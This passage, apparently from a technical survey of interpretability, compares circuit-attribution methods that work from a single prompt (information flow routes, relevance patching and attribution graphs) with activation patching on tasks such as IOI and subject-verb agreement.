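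Haklay and colleagues' experiments all avoid this case. The IOI prompts replace names with other names in the same sentence, the Greater-Than prompts replace one two-digit token, and Winobias uses a mean over 16 reference prompts. If those prompts come from the same template, they match position by position, because every profession and pronoun is one token long.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, makes the requirement explicit. It builds prompt pairs from the columns of a table and then enforces equal token lengths within each pair. (It also uses the word "schema", but for the layout of the table.)

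For ordinary text, writing a matching corrupted prompt can be harder than dividing the clean prompt into spans. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that matched clean and corrupted prompts are feasible for templated tasks like IOI and Greater-Than but much harder to produce for natural text or multi-step behaviour, and gives this as a reason to develop attribution methods that need no corrupted prompt.

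## Attribution from a single prompt

Some methods need only the prompt on which the model shows the behaviour. They split the model's computation on that prompt into parts and estimate how much each part contributes. Without a second run, there are no token positions to align. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) introduced one such method to study any prediction, including those in ordinary text that fits no template.

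### A graph of one prompt

In Ferrando and Voita's graph, each node is the model's state at one token position, and each edge is a computation that contributes to a later state. Every position has two nodes per layer, one after the attention heads and one after the MLP. For the fourteen-token prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small has 336 nodes above the token embeddings.

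Two edges lead into each state after an MLP: the MLP's output and the residual connection, which carries the old state forward unchanged. A state after attention has an edge from every position up to its own. To get these edges, Ferrando and Voita split a head's output at position t into one term for each position it reads from:

output(t) = α₁·f(x₁) + … + α_t·f(x_t)

Here x_j is the state at position j, f(x_j) is the vector that the head copies from it, and α_j is the attention weight. Treating the attention weights as constants makes each term depend on only one earlier state. At the final "to", adding the 168 terms from the twelve heads of one layer to the old state gives the new one.

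### Scoring edges by proximity

Each state y is now a sum of vectors, y = z₁ + … + z_m. Ferrando and Voita score a vector by how close it is to the sum:

proximity(z_j, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z_j − y‖₁, 0)

importance(z_j, y) = proximity(z_j, y) / (sum of the proximities of all m vectors)

The notation ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. In this invented example, three vectors add up to y = (3, 3), whose length is 6:

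| Vector | Entries | Distance from y | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old state | (3, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0.57 |
| Head A, reading "Mary" | (1, 2) | 3 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Head B, reading "John" | (−1, 0) | 7 | 0 | 0 |

An entry no larger than the matching entry of y raises a vector's proximity if the two have the same sign, and lowers it if their signs are opposite. Head B lowered the first entry from 4 to 3, but its importance is 0 because its contribution has the opposite sign to the result. The formula also doesn't take the model's answer into account, so a head that supplies much of the state scores highly even if what it supplies has no bearing on the choice between "Mary" and "John".

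### Tracing back from the prediction

The algorithm builds the graph from the top down:

1. Start with the last state at the token where the model makes its prediction.
2. Score every edge into that state, and keep the edges whose importance exceeds a threshold τ.
3. Do the same for each state that a kept edge comes from, and continue down to the token embeddings.

One forward pass supplies all the activations. Ferrando and Voita used a threshold of 0.04 to draw graphs for single sentences in GPT-2 small, 0.03 to compare its heads across many sentences, and 0.01 for graphs of Llama 2.

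The threshold applies to each edge, not to the whole path. With a threshold of 0.04, two consecutive edges of importance 0.05 both stay in the graph, although together they account for only about 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the state at the top. The graph can therefore contain long chains of weak links. MLP edges tend to score higher than attention edges because the method splits attention into many terms but leaves each MLP whole.

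### Known circuits, with extra heads

To compare their method with patching, Ferrando and Voita built graphs for many IOI sentences in GPT-2 small. They counted how often each head appeared in the graphs, at any position. Wang and colleagues had already found most of the frequent heads by patching, but several heads that appeared in nearly every graph were not in the published circuit.

Ferrando and Voita then counted heads for sentences with three different names. The extra heads appeared about as often there, so subtracting one set of frequencies from the other removed them. The previous token heads were important in both sets, which suggests that they are not specific to IOI. The two sets of prompts don't have to match token by token because the comparison uses only a count for each head.

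On Greater-Than, the heads known from patching were again among the most important, together with many others. Ferrando and Voita first compared these prompts with the usual corrupted ones, in which the start year ends in 01, and found that the same heads were important for both. They explain that a start year ending in 01 still requires a greater end year, since 00 would be wrong. When they used a start year ending in 00 instead, the greater-than heads became less important. They take this difference as evidence that patching is fragile, because its results depend on the choice of corrupted prompt.

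Patching results do depend on that choice, but the 01 comparison doesn't contradict them. A head can be equally active for "1741" and "1701" but write different information, such as "later than 41" in one run and "later than 01" in the other. A count of how often the head is active would show no difference, but patching exchanges the information itself, so it can change the answer.

The method took 5 seconds on the IOI task, while Conmy and colleagues had reported 8 minutes for ACDC with 50 examples. The two times come from different papers, so the ratio of 100 is approximate. Edge attribution patching is also much faster than ACDC, so speed alone is a weak reason to give up the corrupted prompt.

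### Heads that merge the pieces of words

The advantage of single-prompt methods is clearer on text that has no natural corrupted version. Ferrando and Voita ran Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences from C4, a large collection of web text, and scored every attention head at every token. They called a head a previous token head if, at least 70% of the time, more than half of its influence came from the previous token. Llama 2-7B has several such heads, and almost all were by far the most important in their layers.

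They also found subword merging heads, which collect information from the earlier pieces of a word. In "waxwing", for example, such a head contributes almost nothing at "w" but brings information from "w" and "ax" to "wing". To qualify, a head had to take more than half of its influence from earlier pieces of the same word at least 70% of the time. Its influence on first pieces had to be almost zero, and it could not be a previous token head. These heads were in the early layers and among the most important there.

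At the first full stop in a text, most layers added almost nothing to the state, and that position functioned like the beginning-of-text marker for later tokens. This happened even when the full stop did not end a sentence, as in "St. Thomas", and would be hard to anticipate when writing a template.

Ferrando and Voita did not check these results with interventions. Their scores show which heads contribute most to the model's states, but not how its predictions would change without those heads.

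### Relevance scores for single neurons

Later methods score components by their effect on the answer. Relevance patching (RelP) does this with gradients and, despite its name, doesn't replace any activations. It computes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model that keeps the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the MLPs' nonlinear scaling factors fixed at their values on the prompt. The copy gives the same output as the original model on that prompt.

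When two signals multiply each other, a further rule halves the gradient through each. For 2 × 3 = 6, ordinary gradient attribution gives each factor a score of 6, for a total of 12. Halving the gradients gives each factor a score of 3, so the total equals the output.

RelP has a paired form, which needs a corrupted prompt, and an unpaired form, which doesn't. If v is a neuron's activation and g is the gradient in the simplified model, the scores are:

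paired score = (v_clean − v_corrupted) · g

unpaired score = v_clean · g

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied both forms to individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. On the subject-verb agreement task of Marks and colleagues, the paired form selected about 200 neurons that reproduced the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly. The researchers tested this in the original model, not the simplified copy, by setting the other neurons to their mean activations.

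Without corrupted prompts, RelP still needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients for good performance. However, the sentences still came from templates, and the measure still contrasted the right verb form with the wrong one.

In a second study, Arora and colleagues dropped both contrasts. They asked the instruction-tuned version of the model questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, and traced back from its five most likely next tokens. For the Dallas question, this gave 257 neurons. They picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

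To check the groups, they multiplied each group's activations by a constant and looked at the model's output. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top prediction. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of a different state. On most of 50 questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. These checks didn't need a second prompt, but they covered only a small, hand-picked part of the circuit.

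### When a zero baseline gives the same ranking

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used unpaired RelP to study how subject-verb agreement develops while a model trains. In Pythia-1B, paired and unpaired scores ranked the top 50 neurons identically and shared 944 of the top 1,024. Letting the gradient pass through other MLPs made a much larger difference. Only 356 of the top 1,024 neurons stayed the same, though 42 of the top 50 did.

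The baseline may have mattered so little because the researchers balanced the data between singular and plural subjects. They measured the preference for the correct verb form, which is "are" minus "is" on plural sentences and "is" minus "are" on singular ones, so the gradient changes sign between the two. In this invented example, one neuron detects plurals and another has the same activation on every sentence. The gradient is 0.2 on plural sentences and −0.2 on singular ones.

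| Neuron | Activation on plural, singular | Unpaired score on plural, singular | Unpaired average | Paired average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural detector | 5, 1 | 1.0, −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Always active | 5, 5 | 1.0, −1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The plural detector's unpaired average is half its paired average, and the always-active neuron scores 0 with both methods. If the gradients are exactly opposite, every neuron's unpaired average is half its paired average, so both methods give the same ranking. Averaging over balanced data then replaces the corrupted prompt. But on a single plural sentence, the unpaired method gives both neurons a score of 1.0 and can't distinguish between them.

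Yao and colleagues used the scores to form hypotheses, which they tested with interventions. They also used another method to choose some candidate neurons. Their final circuit had 18 neurons and one attention head. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb. Swapping in activations from a sentence with the opposite kind of subject had 83% of the effect of changing the subject itself.

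The swap test needs aligned pairs, even though the unpaired scores don't. Yao and colleagues took 80 sentences from Wikipedia and wrote the second version of each by hand, for example "The origin of Imagism" to match "The origins of Imagism". They used only sentences in which each form of the subject is a single token. The circuit did nearly as well here, scoring 73% on the averaging test and 82% on the swap test.

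### Anthropic's attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) presents graphs built from interpretable features instead of neurons or whole heads. The team trained a separate network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs with a small number of active features. Each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

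For a given prompt, the method replaces the MLPs with the transcoder, holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, and adds an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLPs' output. The resulting model's output exactly matches the original model's on that prompt. Since the remaining interactions are linear, the weight of an edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by its connection strength to the second. A feature's input is the sum of the weights of its incoming edges.

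The method needs no second prompt, and each node in the graph is a feature at a specific token position. The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the parts that most influence the output. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes while reducing the share of behaviour the graph explains by about 20%.

In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59. The graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had computed the last digit from 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, even though 6 + 6 ends in 2.

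They also compared the graphs with interventions more systematically. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The simplified model and the real model responded similarly to a change one layer after it was made, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a library that builds these graphs for popular open-weights models.

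### Comparing graphs across prompts

A graph for one prompt can keep every position separate because it doesn't have to agree with any other graph. To say something about a task, however, researchers have to combine graphs, and the need for dataset alignment returns. They have to give up some information about position or choose roles that the prompts share:

| Study | What the researchers combine across prompts | What this leaves out |
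|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and Voita, IOI | How often each head appears in the graphs | Where in the sentence the head reads and writes |
| Yao and colleagues | Neuron scores at the subject, the end of the preposition and the last token | Effects at other tokens |
| Ameisen and colleagues, connections between features | The strength of each connection, adjusted for how often both features are active | Information that attention moves between positions |

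Yao and colleagues needed shared roles because their prepositions vary in length, from "near" to "to the side of". They labelled the last token of each preposition, much as Wang and colleagues labelled single tokens in IOI.

A role can cover tokens that the model handles differently. Yao and colleagues' circuit kept working under most changes to the sentences but failed when they added an adverb at the end, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The last token still has the same role, since the model predicts the verb there, but it is now an adverb instead of a noun. A neuron that helps predict the verb at a noun may not do so at an adverb.

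Ameisen and colleagues' connection strengths don't depend on any prompt. With millions of features, however, many pairs have a strong connection but are never active together. To reduce this interference, the researchers multiply the connection strength V between features i and j by a factor based on their activations a_i and a_j:

adjusted strength = V · mean(a_i · a_j) / mean(a_j)

If the features are never active together, the mean of the product is 0 and the connection disappears. This average doesn't depend on token indices, so the prompts can have any length. But it covers only influence within a single position, and explaining a task like IOI also requires showing how information gets from one name to the end of the sentence.

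### Larger circuits and generic components

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same but Different*, used path patching and information flow routes to compare how models handle English and Chinese. They report that the single-prompt method, information flow routes, tends to give larger circuits with more generic components than path patching does.

In BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, how often each head appeared in English IOI graphs had a correlation of 0.72 with how often it appeared in Chinese IOI graphs. The correlation between English IOI and an unrelated English task about verb tense was still 0.48, so a researcher who looked only at the first number could overestimate how much of the overlap is specific to IOI.

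The tense task shows why researchers may need a method that doesn't require matched prompts. In English, "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" calls for "walked", and reversing the two times changes the answer to "walk". In Chinese, the verb has the same form in both cases, so no pair of prompts gives two different answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues could still build information flow graphs for both languages. In Qwen2-0.5B, they found a head that copies the verb in both languages and another that promotes past-tense forms and is often active only in English.

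Ferrando and Voita regard finding the generic components as an advantage, since the model does use them to make the prediction. They can filter these components out by comparing two sets of prompts, whereas patching between aligned prompts never reveals mechanisms that act the same way in both. This is a good argument if the question is how the model produces its answer. Explaining how it chooses "Mary" over "John" requires the filter, and the filter's result depends on the contrasting prompts, just as patching results do.

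### Fixed attention and missing interventions

Information flow routes, RelP and attribution graphs all hold attention patterns fixed, so they can show what a head copied from a token but not why it attended to that token. In the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model complete with "DAG", the word "National" has almost no influence in the attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by directing attention to the other words.

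The IOI circuit depends heavily on influence through attention, because its S-inhibition heads work by steering the name movers' attention. A gradient through the simplified model misses this effect because the model holds attention fixed. The position-aware method of Haklay and colleagues avoids this by scoring queries and keys separately, but its usual form needs a baseline from other prompts. Information flow routes can still include an S-inhibition head if its output is a large enough part of the state at the last token, but the graph wouldn't show that the head works by changing attention.

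Ameisen and colleagues defend holding attention fixed as a way to first explain what the model computes given where it attends, and then explain why it attends there. This is reasonable, but their graphs cover only the first part. They also held attention fixed in their perturbation experiments, so those experiments can't reveal effects that work by changing where the model attends.

Ferrando and Voita also defend not intervening on the model. Removing a component can understate its importance if others take over, as the backup name movers do in IOI. Attribution avoids this because it leaves the model's computation unchanged. But a component can have a high proximity score even if no later component uses what it contributed to the state.

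Checking a graph with a few interventions takes little compute. Yao and colleagues report that testing a set of components on an evaluation dataset took one or two seconds on a single GPU. Replacing activations with zeros or pooled averages doesn't require an aligned pair of prompts, so researchers can do it even on ordinary text, though it may disrupt the model.
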